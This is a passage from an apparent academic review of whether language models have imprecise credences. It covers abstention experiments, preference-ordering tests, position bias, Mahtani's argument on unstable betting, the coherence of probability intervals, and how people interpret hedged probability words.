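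Wang and colleagues concede that a model's real credence might match its decisions better than its reports do, but most of the models would then have to be nearly certain of their answers to questions they usually got wrong. The lack of abstentions is also not evidence for or against imprecise credences. Answering at a penalty of 0.1 is consistent with exact credences, since no exact credence makes abstaining best on a four-option question, but the same models were just as willing to answer when the penalty was a thousand times larger.

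*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the opposite problem, in which models abstain often but for the wrong reason. Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models on 500 trivia questions. Some prompts stated a threshold, and some added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

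| Prompt | No threshold | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

The extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had no such effect, and without the line the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. Other changes to the wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At 0.75, a request to be brief reduced abstentions to 9%, and a sentence that permitted abstention but mentioned no threshold raised them to 55%.

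Turning these decisions into inequalities would give contradictory bounds, because declining at a threshold of 0.5 implies a credence of at most 0.5, while answering the same question at 0.9 implies a credence of at least 0.9. Without the "I abstain" line, models declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and the worst model did so on 40.1%. Under maximality, a representor running from below 0.5 to above 0.9 would permit both declining at 0.5 and answering at 0.9, but a habit that depends on wording is a far better explanation, since one line of formatting can change most of a model's decisions.

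Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. He scored them from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule exactly). The twelve versions averaged 0.037. Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they barely adjusted their abstentions on their own answers. Moon tested no frontier models, and Kalai and colleagues' results suggest that those respond better.

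Training can make a model abstain selectively without giving it a stable attitude to the questions. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 7B to answer only when a separate estimate of its accuracy exceeded the stated threshold. With four thresholds in the training data, the model seemed to comply, answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model went back to answering 93% of questions at 0.75. A model that had suspended judgment on those questions would have no reason to start answering them when asked to be brief.

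The most encouraging result comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which studied Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. The model's abstentions followed both its confidence, measured beforehand, and the threshold in the prompt. It gave its confidence too little weight, so an extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold. When the prompt stated no threshold, the model tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39%. An agent with exact credences would do the same if it treated a wrong answer as a loss of about 0.63 points. Gemma's abstentions can therefore be explained without a set of probability functions, although the model switched between answering and abstaining gradually rather than at a sharp cutoff.

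Researchers have mostly studied open-ended factual questions. Under the penalties they used, an exact credence can justify abstaining on almost any of these questions, so even a model that followed the threshold perfectly would give no evidence for or against imprecise credences. A yes/no test with a penalty just below 1 would give some evidence, if the model has first shown that it adjusts to penalties when it knows the odds.

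### Questions that a preference order leaves open

Researchers can also ask models about somebody else's incomplete preferences, where logic determines whether "can't decide" is the correct answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b this way. Each model read a list of someone's preferences and answered questions about it, some of which the list did not settle.

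Suppose a person prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *d*. This ranking doesn't determine whether the person prefers *a* and *d* together to *b* and *c* together, because the first bundle has both the best item and the worst. On almost every such pair, all four models chose the bundle with the best item, and they seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. They chose that bundle even when it contained one item and the other contained twenty. When Hosseini and colleagues let the models write and run code, the answers to these questions were always wrong, because the programs contained the same assumption.

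The results differed when the list gave only some comparisons between single items. The model then had to look for a chain, such as *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, that would settle whether the person preferred *a* to *c*. When no chain existed, Claude and Gemini often gave a definite answer or rejected the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b tended to make the opposite mistake, calling two items incomparable after an incomplete search. They sometimes answered "can't decide" because they had missed an answer that the list contained.

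Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as one of several options helped on only some tasks. It improved Gemini's recognition of open comparisons but led Claude to choose that option even when the list gave enough information to decide. The format of a question can thus cause or suppress abstentions, and a format that forces a choice removes them.

These experiments test how models reason about preferences they are given, so they don't show whether the models' own preferences are complete. But a model that fills the gaps in another person's preferences without noticing may do the same when an interpreter asks about its own. A full set of definite answers from such a model is therefore poor evidence that its preferences were complete before anyone asked.

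## Whether inconsistent choices come from noise, several orderings or a set of credences

A model that lacks a preference between two options may abstain if the experiment allows it. Many experiments require it to pick one, so a missing preference can appear only in its picks. Suppose a model must choose between A and B in a hundred separate conversations and picks A in 67 of them. At least three processes could produce that record, and they have different implications for the model's credences.

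### Three explanations of a changing answer

Most researchers assume that the model has one ordering of the options and makes random errors. On this account each option has a fixed score. Whenever the model chooses, a random error shifts each score, and the model picks the option whose shifted score is higher. In the best-known version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking option *i* over option *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

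P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, the model picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. All models with independent errors of the same kind satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates.

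Alternatively, the model may have several complete orderings and draw one at random, with fixed probabilities, each time it answers. Such a mixture can produce cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. But the rates of these three results can add up to at most 2, because any single ordering can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons.

The remaining explanation is that the model has one unchanging set of credences that leaves some choices open. When members of the set rank two options differently, the unanimity rule gives no preference between them, and the model may pick either. This hypothesis implies steady choices where the members agree, but not how often the model will pick each option where they disagree, so it is much harder to refute than the other two.

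### Three orderings that make a cycle

Suppose exactly one of three states will occur, and tickets A, B and C each pay $1 in a different state. A representor has three members.

| Member | Probability A pays | Probability B pays | Probability C pays | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | C, A, B |

If a model draws one member of the representor at random for each answer, it picks A over B two times in three, because members 1 and 3 both rank A higher. It also picks B over C and C over A two times in three each. These rates form a cycle and add up to 2, the most that any mixture allows. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with the members as voters.

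Under the unanimity rule, the same three members yield no preference between any two options, because member 2 ranks B above A, member 3 ranks C above B, and member 1 ranks A above C. If the agent tossed a fair coin whenever it had no preference, each rate would be 50% and the cycle would disappear.

An interpreter who averaged the members' credences would give each ticket a probability of 1/3 and conclude that the agent is indifferent. Raising ticket A's prize to $1.10 would make an indifferent agent prefer A, but it changes no member's ordering. The sampling model therefore still picks A over B two times in three, and the unanimity rule still gives no preference between them.

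An interpreter needs other evidence to distinguish the sampling model from an undecided one. The sampling model's rates come from its weights, so they should stay near two thirds when the interpreter rewords the question, whereas anything, including the wording, might sway an undecided model. The sampling model might also keep one ordering for a whole conversation. If so, its answers to all three questions would never form a cycle within a conversation, but answers from three separate conversations would form one a third of the time (8/27 for one direction and 1/27 for the other). Consistency within a conversation is weak evidence by itself, because a model can read its earlier answers and match them.

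### A test of the single ordering

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise explains inconsistent choices, then fitted several orderings to the choices. They gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. The models picked the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the city with the larger population, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model repeatedly compared every pair in both orders, under four wordings and with random letters as labels.

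Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by average win rate and, instead of assuming the Bradley–Terry formula, fitted a curve that predicts each pair's result from the gap between the two averages. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell as the gap grew. They simulated 1,000 datasets from it and measured how far each one fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. The real data's shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases, and this held when they analyzed each wording and order separately. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

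Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of the excess shortfall here. With wording and order fixed, the typical excess ranged from about 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. At the low end of that range, a single ordering describes the choices very well.

The test also rules out only independent errors. Suppose A is a joke, B is the same joke with a typo, and C is an unrelated joke. Whatever makes a model misjudge A on one occasion will make it misjudge B in the same way, so it might pick A over B 99% of the time, B over C 55% of the time and A over C 57% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 99% for the last comparison, yet one ordering with shared errors explains all three percentages. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate shared errors from multiple orderings.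 A cycle of majorities, like the one GPT-OSS 20B produced, is stronger evidence against a single ordering, because shared errors can't create a cycle if, on every pair, they are as likely to favor one option as the other.

### How many orderings the mixture needs

The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted allows up to five orderings. The model draws ordering *k* with a fixed probability and then, with probability αₖ, ignores it and tosses a fair coin. Otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ordering's scores:

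P(*i* over *j* under ordering *k*) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))

They report an effective number of orderings, which accounts for the weights. Two equally weighted orderings count as 2, while two weighted 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
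| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. The values close to 5 also need caution, because five was the maximum and the method recovered mixtures of five orderings less well in simulations.

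To check that the extra orderings weren't improving the fit just by adding flexibility, Chawla and colleagues predicted choices on pairs they had left out of the fitting. The mixture predicted clearly better than a single ordering on the car dilemmas and half-lives. On jokes and cities the advantage was small or absent, so OLMo's 4.86 orderings of cities probably don't mean much.

The mixture also does not account for all the inconsistency. In eight of the 28 cases, the fitted mixture had only one ordering, yet the models' choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than independent errors allow. The clearest example is OLMo on half-lives, with an excess shortfall of nearly 8 percentage points. Some other process, perhaps shared errors, must be involved.

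Chawla and colleagues use the coin toss in the formula to handle refusals. They observe that models often refuse to choose, especially in ethical dilemmas, and may say that they are picking at random. They count such a reply as an ordinary choice if it includes a valid label and discard it otherwise. The coin toss also applies equally to every pair, so with α = 0.2, a model could never pick any item more than 90% of the time, however obvious the choice. A representor instead implies steady choices on some pairs and open ones on others. Testing for that pattern would require a separate α for each pair and a record of which pairs drew the refusals.

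### What a ranking of cities says about credence

When a model answers that Denver is larger than Louisville, an interpreter can conclude at most that the model's credence in that proposition is 0.5 or more. Such answers order cities by population, not propositions by credence or options by preference.

For this reason, even a cycle in the answers can be rational. Suppose an agent has one exact credence function, which gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three rankings of cities by size, ABC, BCA and CAB. It then has a credence of 2/3 that A is larger than B, 2/3 that B is larger than C, and 2/3 that C is larger than A. If it earns a point for each correct answer, it should give these three answers every time. They are bets on three different propositions, so they break no axiom of preference. Such credences would be unusual, but they show that a cycle in factual answers doesn't by itself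 count against exact credences. The car dilemmas are different because the model chooses among the same people each time.

The mixture's components for cities do at least resemble hypotheses. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the component with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Reading the 41% as a credence of 0.41 that Denver is among the three largest cities is open to Keeling and Street's doubts about equating frequencies with credences, because the weight estimates how often the model answers in a certain way. The components could instead be read as members of a representor. Forced answers can't decide between these interpretations, because they contain no odds.

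### Completeness by instruction

A forced choice also makes preferences look complete. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. The prompt told each model to reply with only A or B and ended with "I choose Option", so that the next word would be the choice. The paper defines completeness as the probability that this word is one of the letters on the menu. Most models scored close to 1, though Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758.

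This index measures whether a model follows the instruction. An agent that could not compare the two investments would also reply A or B if told to, and so get a perfect score. It is unclear where the missing quarter of Llama's probability went, but some may have gone to formatting marks such as asterisks, so a low score need not mean incomparability either.

Buchanan and Foster say that a model prefers A to B when it gives the letter A a higher probability. Any two numbers stand in some order, so the model has a preference or an exact tie for every pair. Its preferences are therefore complete in the decision theorist's sense, as they would be even for a network with random weights. Buchanan and Foster note that the ordering within a single menu is also transitive, because it follows the order of the probabilities.

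They also show that sampling a word at temperature *T* is exactly equivalent to adding an independent random error, scaled by *T*, to every word's score and then picking the highest. So when a model answers in one word, its choices within each menu are exactly those of a single ordering plus noise. This doesn't settle whether the scores stay the same from one menu to the next. The table shows results for six of the twelve models, where 1 is a perfect score.

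| Model | Completeness | Treating identical options alike | Transitivity | Stability when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |

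Buchanan and Foster's high transitivity scores are compatible with Chawla and colleagues' results. Buchanan and Foster check only whether the direction of preference is consistent after correcting for position, while strong stochastic transitivity also constrains how often each option wins. Two stated numbers are also easier to rank consistently than people or jokes.

### Why position effects are not imprecision

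Buchanan and Foster tested whether models treat identical options alike by offering them the same investment as both option A and option B. A score of 1 means the model split its choices evenly, and a score near 0 means it almost always picked the same letter. GPT-4o scored 0.009, which corresponds to picking one letter more than 99% of the time. Six of the seven open models favored the first option.

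Imprecise credences can't explain why a model picks one lettered option over an exact copy of it. Every probability function, combined with any utility function, gives an option the same value as its exact copy. All members of the representor therefore agree that the two are equally good, so the unanimity rule gives indifference. The model's choice of letter reflects only a habit of breaking ties.

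Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, since the investor gets the same investment either way, but the habit distorts what an interpreter infers from other pairs. Suppose the letter A gets a bonus of 4 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and the model's real preference for investment X over Y is worth 1. With X listed as A, the gap in favor of A is 5, and the model picks X 99% of the time. With Y listed as A, the gap in favor of A is 3, and the model picks X only 5% of the time. An interpreter who used only the first order would infer an almost certain preference for X. One who pooled both orders would find X chosen 52% of the time and might infer indecision. Buchanan and Foster take half the difference between the gaps, (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which recovers the real preference. Without the bonus, a model with that preference would pick X 73% of the time.

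The order of the options may still decide choices that a set of credences leaves open. An interpreter can test for this by measuring how much better the second option must be before the model switches to it, first with identical options and then with two bets on uncertain events. If the required improvement is the same in both cases, that suggests the model gives the first option a fixed bonus. If it is much larger for the bets, that would suggest the model has no settled preference between them.

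Adding a third investment with a lower return and higher risk than the other two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 means the odds between those two changed by a factor of about 15. None of the three explanations predicts this. Independent errors would not change those odds, every ordering that favors higher returns and lower risk ranks the new option last, and none of the four decision rules for sets of credences makes the choice between the original two depend on it. The models are apparently responding to the layout of the menu. Buchanan and Foster tested them without extended reasoning, and allowing it might reduce such effects.

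### Mahtani on unstable betting

If answers so often change for other reasons, an interpreter needs a basis for connecting the changes with imprecise credences. The philosopher Anna Mahtani (2016) gives one in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. Mahtani considers an agent deciding whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if R is true. If its probabilities for R range from 0.1 to 0.8, it will reliably buy below $0.10 and reliably refuse above $0.80. At $0.45 it might do either, and could easily have done the opposite with the same evidence and preferences. An agent with an exact credence of 0.5 is unstable in this way only at $0.50.

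She compares this to guessing whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets after a brief look. People will answer if there is a prize, but a coin toss or a passing feeling may decide which answer they give. She expects such choices to vary over time too. The agent might buy tickets at both $0.50 and $0.51 at ten o'clock, but refuse both five minutes later if the bookmaker loses the slips and repeats the offer.

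Mahtani uses this point against replies to Elga, such as Chandler's, that require the agent to foresee its response to Bet B. An agent that decides on a whim can't foresee its own choice, so these replies don't apply to the people imprecise credences were meant to describe.

Defenders of imprecise credences have several answers:

- Gamma-maximin may only be a model of rational choice, or the agent's credences may be vague or shift over time, so that unstable choices are compatible with the rule. Mahtani accepts that this may save the rule, but it gives up the predictability that the answer to Elga needs.
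- The agent may have to treat the two bets as one sequence, or make a plan and keep to it, while remaining free to waver elsewhere. Mahtani thinks these proposals pass her test, though they still face Elga's original objections.
- Refusing both bets may be rational if the agent genuinely changes its mind in between, as Sarah Moss argues. Mahtani agrees, but Elga can rule this out by offering the bets in quick succession on something trivial.

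Those who think rationality requires exact credences also face a difficulty. They may say that an agent whose betting wavers can still have an exact credence, either somewhere in the brain or as an average of its betting dispositions. But then having exact credences doesn't guarantee that the agent will take at least one of Elga's bets. If they say instead that exact credences require stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational in the ordinary sense of the word.

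Mahtani claims only that instability is typical of imprecise credences. An agent with imprecise credences could still make perfectly stable choices if it adopted an arbitrary policy of accepting every bet that its evidence leaves open. The hypothetical language model that always declines to trade at $0.40 and $0.50 may be such a case, which is a reason to remove the option of declining. *The Dispositional Account of Credence* ties the formal model of an agent still more closely to the agent's choices. It replaces the set of credence functions with a set of such sets, which represents the dispositions to choose that fix the agent's credal state.

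An interpreter can test whether a language model's choices are stable by repeating the same offer, but a model whose choices vary need not have imprecise credences. The table gives the chance that each of three agents buys the R ticket. The first has an exact credence of 0.60 and makes random errors, buying at price *x* with probability 1 / (1 + exp((*x* − 0.60)/0.1)). The second uses a credence of 0.40 half the time and 0.80 the other half. The third has a representor whose credences range from 0.40 to 0.80.

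| Price | Exact credence with errors | Two credences, sampled equally | Representor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| $0.50 | 73% | 50% | any rate |
| $0.70 | 27% | 50% | any rate |
| $0.90 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

A steady slope suggests errors, and a flat stretch suggests sampling or a representor. The user's settings also matter. At a temperature close to zero, a model almost always gives its most likely answer, so its choices look stable whatever its credences are.

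Repeating the offers with a ticket that has a known 60% chance of winning separates errors from the other two explanations. An error-prone model should choose inconsistently over the same range of prices for both tickets, while a model with a representor, or with several credences in R, should do so over a much narrower range for the ticket with known odds.

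## Probability intervals and hedged words in what language models say

Bounding a model's credences from its choices takes many prompts. A quicker method is to ask the model for a lower and an upper probability. Models also indicate rough ranges without being asked when they write that an outcome is "likely" or will "probably not" happen. But a model may report a range for several reasons besides having an imprecise credence.

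### When a set of intervals is coherent

Suppose a question has three possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and a model gives each answer an interval.

| Answer | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 |

These intervals describe a representor only if some probability function fits inside all of them. The lower bounds must therefore add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. Here the sums are 0.9 and 1.5, so the intervals meet this condition. If the lower bounds had added up to 1.1, a model that paid the lower bound for a $1 ticket on each answer would have spent $1.10 to collect $1. If the upper bounds had added up to 0.9, a model that sold all three tickets at their upper bounds would have received $0.90 and owed $1.

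A stricter condition is that every bound must be reachable, meaning that some function in the set attains it. *Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022) derives the test for upper bounds. A function that gives one answer its upper probability must still give every other answer at least its lower probability, so

upper bound of one answer + lower bounds of all the others ≤ 1.

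A's upper bound fails because adding it to the lower bounds of B and C gives 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.3, which is more than 1. B and C need at least 0.4 between them, so A's upper bound must drop to 0.6. The test for a lower bound adds it to the upper bounds of the other answers and requires a total of at least 1. The other five bounds pass, and the corrected representor is a triangle with corners (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

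The same correction follows from the model's prices. If it would buy a ticket on B at $0.30 and one on C at $0.10, it would pay $0.40 for a pair that wins $1 unless A is right. That is equivalent to selling a ticket on A at $0.60, but the model reported that it would not sell one for less than $0.90. These prices are inconsistent, but no combination of bets at them would guarantee the model a loss. *The intersection probability* (2022) explains the two terms Peter Walley used for this distinction. Bounds avoid sure loss if some probability function satisfies them all, and they are coherent if each bound is also reached by such a function.

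Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the incoherence of single-number forecasts by the sure loss they allowed. They asked models for the probabilities of events defined by stock returns and used linear programs to find the largest profit that someone betting against those probabilities could guarantee. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. The same calculation would work for intervals if the opponent sold bets to the model at its lower bounds and bought them at its upper bounds. However, a model that gave every event an interval from 0 to 1 would never lose anything, so passing the test means little unless the intervals are narrow enough to commit the model to some bets.

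### Four prompts and a checking loop

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, designed prompts to elicit two kinds of uncertainty. They call uncertainty first-order when it comes from the question itself, for instance because the question has several correct answers. "England", "Wales" and "United Kingdom", for example, are all defensible answers to the question of which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. All other uncertainty is second-order, including any the model could resolve by learning more.

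They used four prompts:

- The betting-price prompt asks for the most the model would pay for a $1 ticket on each answer, and the prices must add up to exactly $1.
- The interval prompt asks for the smallest probability the model considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible.
- The credal-set prompt asks for one probability per answer. The researchers put it to several models, or to one model several times, and take the lowest and highest replies as the bounds.
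- The possibility prompt asks how plausible each answer is, from 0 to 1, and how plausible it is that some unlisted answer is correct. These scores need not add up to 1.

A program checks the replies to the first two prompts and asks again until they pass. Betting prices must be non-negative and add up to 1. For intervals, Yang and colleagues state both conditions on the sums but check only the lower bounds. Neither condition tests reachability, so the intervals for A, B and C would pass.

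Yang and colleagues score the betting prices by their entropy, which is highest when the prices are spread evenly over the answers. For the other prompts they use a measure called maximum mean imprecision. For a single answer, this is the upper bound minus the lower, and for a whole list it is the largest such gap for any group of answers. The number of groups doubles with every added answer, so they use an upper limit that is easier to calculate, 1 minus the sum of the lower bounds. For A, B and C this gives 0.1, which is also the exact value once A's upper bound has been corrected. But when they test whether a particular answer is correct, they use the width of that answer's interval. The reported width for A is 0.4, four times the coherent width, and the program would not detect the error.

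### What the intervals tracked

In the first experiment, Yang and colleagues used an artificial task to control both kinds of uncertainty. GPT-5-mini saw examples of a hidden rule that moved each letter of a string 13 places along the alphabet, shifted the whole string by one position and put some letters in lower case at random. It then had to transform a new string, and any capitalization counted as correct. The random lower case meant there were several correct answers, while extra examples helped the model learn the rule.

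With 80 examples, Yang and colleagues raised the chance of lower case from 0 to 0.5. Uncertainty rose roughly in a straight line when measured by the model's ordinary stated confidence or by the entropy of its betting prices. The interval and credal-set scores stayed almost flat, and the possibility score moved somewhat. They then fixed the chance at 0.25 and increased the number of examples up to 80. The model made fewer errors and its intervals narrowed, but its ordinary confidence did not reflect the improvement.

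A further experiment tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of real questions, with 200 sampled from each, and was repeated five times. The entropy of the betting prices separated ambiguous questions from clear ones better than the other methods compared, including asking the model directly how likely a question was to be ambiguous. On one dataset, the true spread of answers could also be estimated from how often each answer appeared alongside the question in a large body of text. The betting prices ranked pairs of questions in the same order as this estimate 73% of the time, compared with 66% for a standard entropy measure.

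The next table covers questions with one correct answer. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, and AmbigQA is a set of open-ended factual questions. For this table, Yang and colleagues used only the unambiguous questions from AmbigQA.

| Method | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, AmbigQA |
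|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 0.859 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.669 |
| Interval | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.713 |
| Credal set | 0.880 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.598 |
| Possibility | 0.874 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Yang and colleagues rank the interval prompt first overall because it did consistently well. For Gemini, it improved on ordinary confidence by 0.04 to 0.05. For GPT-5, the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so a single number did about as well as two. When questions could be ambiguous as well as hard, the product of the betting prices' entropy and an imprecision score separated right from wrong answers better than any single score they compared it with.

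In the self-reflection experiment, the model chose an answer to each AmbigQA question and gave probability intervals for the candidate answers. Yang and colleagues checked which rule best predicted its choices. Choosing the answer with the highest lower bound predicted them best, ahead of choosing the one with the highest upper bound, single probability, or expected utility. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, choosing the highest lower bound is gamma-maximin.

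This is suggestive, but most such questions can't distinguish the rules. If a model adds the same margin on both sides of each best guess, the answer with the highest lower bound also has the highest upper bound and the highest midpoint. Questions are informative when these rankings disagree, for example when one answer has an interval from 0.40 to 0.50 and another from 0.35 to 0.60.

### Answering in the format of the question

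A model that must give two numbers will do so whatever its credal state. Someone with an exact credence of 0.7 who had to name the smallest plausible and largest defensible probability might well say 0.6 and 0.8, because the word "defensible" prompts them to consider what other reasonable people think. The checking loop also discards replies that violate the condition, so the lower bounds the interpreter sees add up to at most 1 even if those in the model's first attempts rarely did. An interpreter who wants to know whether a model is coherent should keep those first attempts.

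The betting-price prompt has the opposite bias, since it rules out imprecise credences. The most an agent is definitely willing to pay for a ticket that pays $1 if an outcome occurs is its lower probability for that outcome. A model with the representor for A, B and C would offer $0.50, $0.30 and $0.10, which add up to $0.90, and the program would make it try again until its prices added up to $1.

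Ambiguous questions raise a further difficulty, because all the conditions on sums assume that exactly one answer is right. If tickets on "England" and "Wales" would both pay, a well-informed agent should offer nearly $1 for each, but the $1 limit on the total forces it to report less. Yang and colleagues avoid this contradiction in their mathematics by treating each probability as the chance that a sampled answer is the one in question. But the interval prompt asks how likely an answer is to be correct, while the credal-set prompt asks how likely someone is to give it as a response, so a model that follows the instructions literally answers a different question for each prompt.

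Still, compliance with the format can't fully explain the intervals. They narrowed as the models learned the rule for transforming strings but barely changed as the lower-case noise grew, which would not happen if the models padded every answer by a fixed margin. The widths evidently reflect how much a model has yet to learn. But an agent with exact credences could report that too. It could know, for example, that its credence of 0.5 in an untested coin landing heads would change a lot after a few tosses. Yang and colleagues concede that they can't fully verify their assumption that the models' reports are approximately rational.

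Two simple controls would help. One is to ask a model for an interval for the probability that a fair coin lands heads. A model that replies "0.45 to 0.55" is widening the interval without reason, because the probability is 0.5. The other is to let the model choose between a single number and an interval, and check whether it gives intervals only when it has little evidence about the proposition.

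### Credence, confidence interval or spread

An interval can reflect something real in a model without describing an imprecise credence. Suppose a model has read that 50 of 100 patients with a certain condition recovered, and it reports "0.40 to 0.60" when asked how likely the next patient is to recover. This could be the range of its representor. It could also be a confidence interval for the long-run recovery rate, because a standard 95% interval calculated from 50 recoveries in 100 has those limits. An agent can be unsure of that rate and still have an exact credence of 0.50 that the next patient will recover, by averaging over the rates it considers possible. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) notes that probability intervals are a convenient way to express such confidence bounds, so the two are easy to confuse.

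Researchers can check confidence intervals against the truth. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues asked models for 99% intervals on estimation questions, and on average only 65% contained the right value. They suggest that models behave as if they ignored the extreme values in their own distribution. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tests whether models' intervals for numerical forecasts widen when their estimates are worse. A credence of 0.40 to 0.60 that one patient will recover can't be right or wrong in this way, since the patient either recovers or doesn't. Overconfidence about quantities therefore doesn't prove that a model's representors are too narrow, though the same tendency could affect both.

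An interval may also summarize the spread of repeated answers. Yang and colleagues produce intervals like this when they give one model the credal-set prompt five times and treat each run as a distinct belief. But the gap between the lowest and highest answers depends on how often one asks. If a model's answers vary randomly around 0.50 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, five answers will span about 0.12 on average and fifty will span about 0.22. An interpreter could therefore make the model look less precise just by asking more often. Ensembles of different models raise similar questions about where the range comes from.

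### How psychologists measured the range of a word

Hedged words also suggest a range of probabilities. In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986), Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues represented a term such as "doubtful" or "likely" by a function that assigns every probability a number from 0 to 1. The number is 0 for probabilities clearly outside the term's meaning, 1 for those clearly within it, and something in between for borderline cases. They estimated these functions experimentally with a modified form of pair comparison. Lyon's curve for a vague credence has the same form, but it describes a person's state of mind rather than the meaning of a word.

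*Verbal probabilities* describes a simpler procedure that asks each participant for the minimum, best estimate and maximum that a phrase could mean. Someone who gives 55%, 70% and 85% for "likely" gets a triangular function that rises from 0 at 55% to 1 at 70% and falls back to 0 at 85%. Averaging the participants' functions gives one curve per phrase. The boundary between neighboring phrases lies where their curves cross.

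Organizations that publish scales for words like "likely" don't quite agree on what they mean. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% to NATO. Ordinary readers differ more. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that individuals are fairly consistent but disagree with each other, so one person's "likely" may mean at least 50% and another's at least 75%. Some studies dispute that individuals are consistent, since context matters. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey, notes that people take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

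Averaging across people can make a word seem vaguer than it is to any one of them. "Possible" covers probabilities from 17% to 89% in the studies that survey cites, but people tend to read it as close to either zero or 50%. A curve averaged over both groups would be wide even if each person had a narrow meaning in mind.

### The numbers that models attach to hedges

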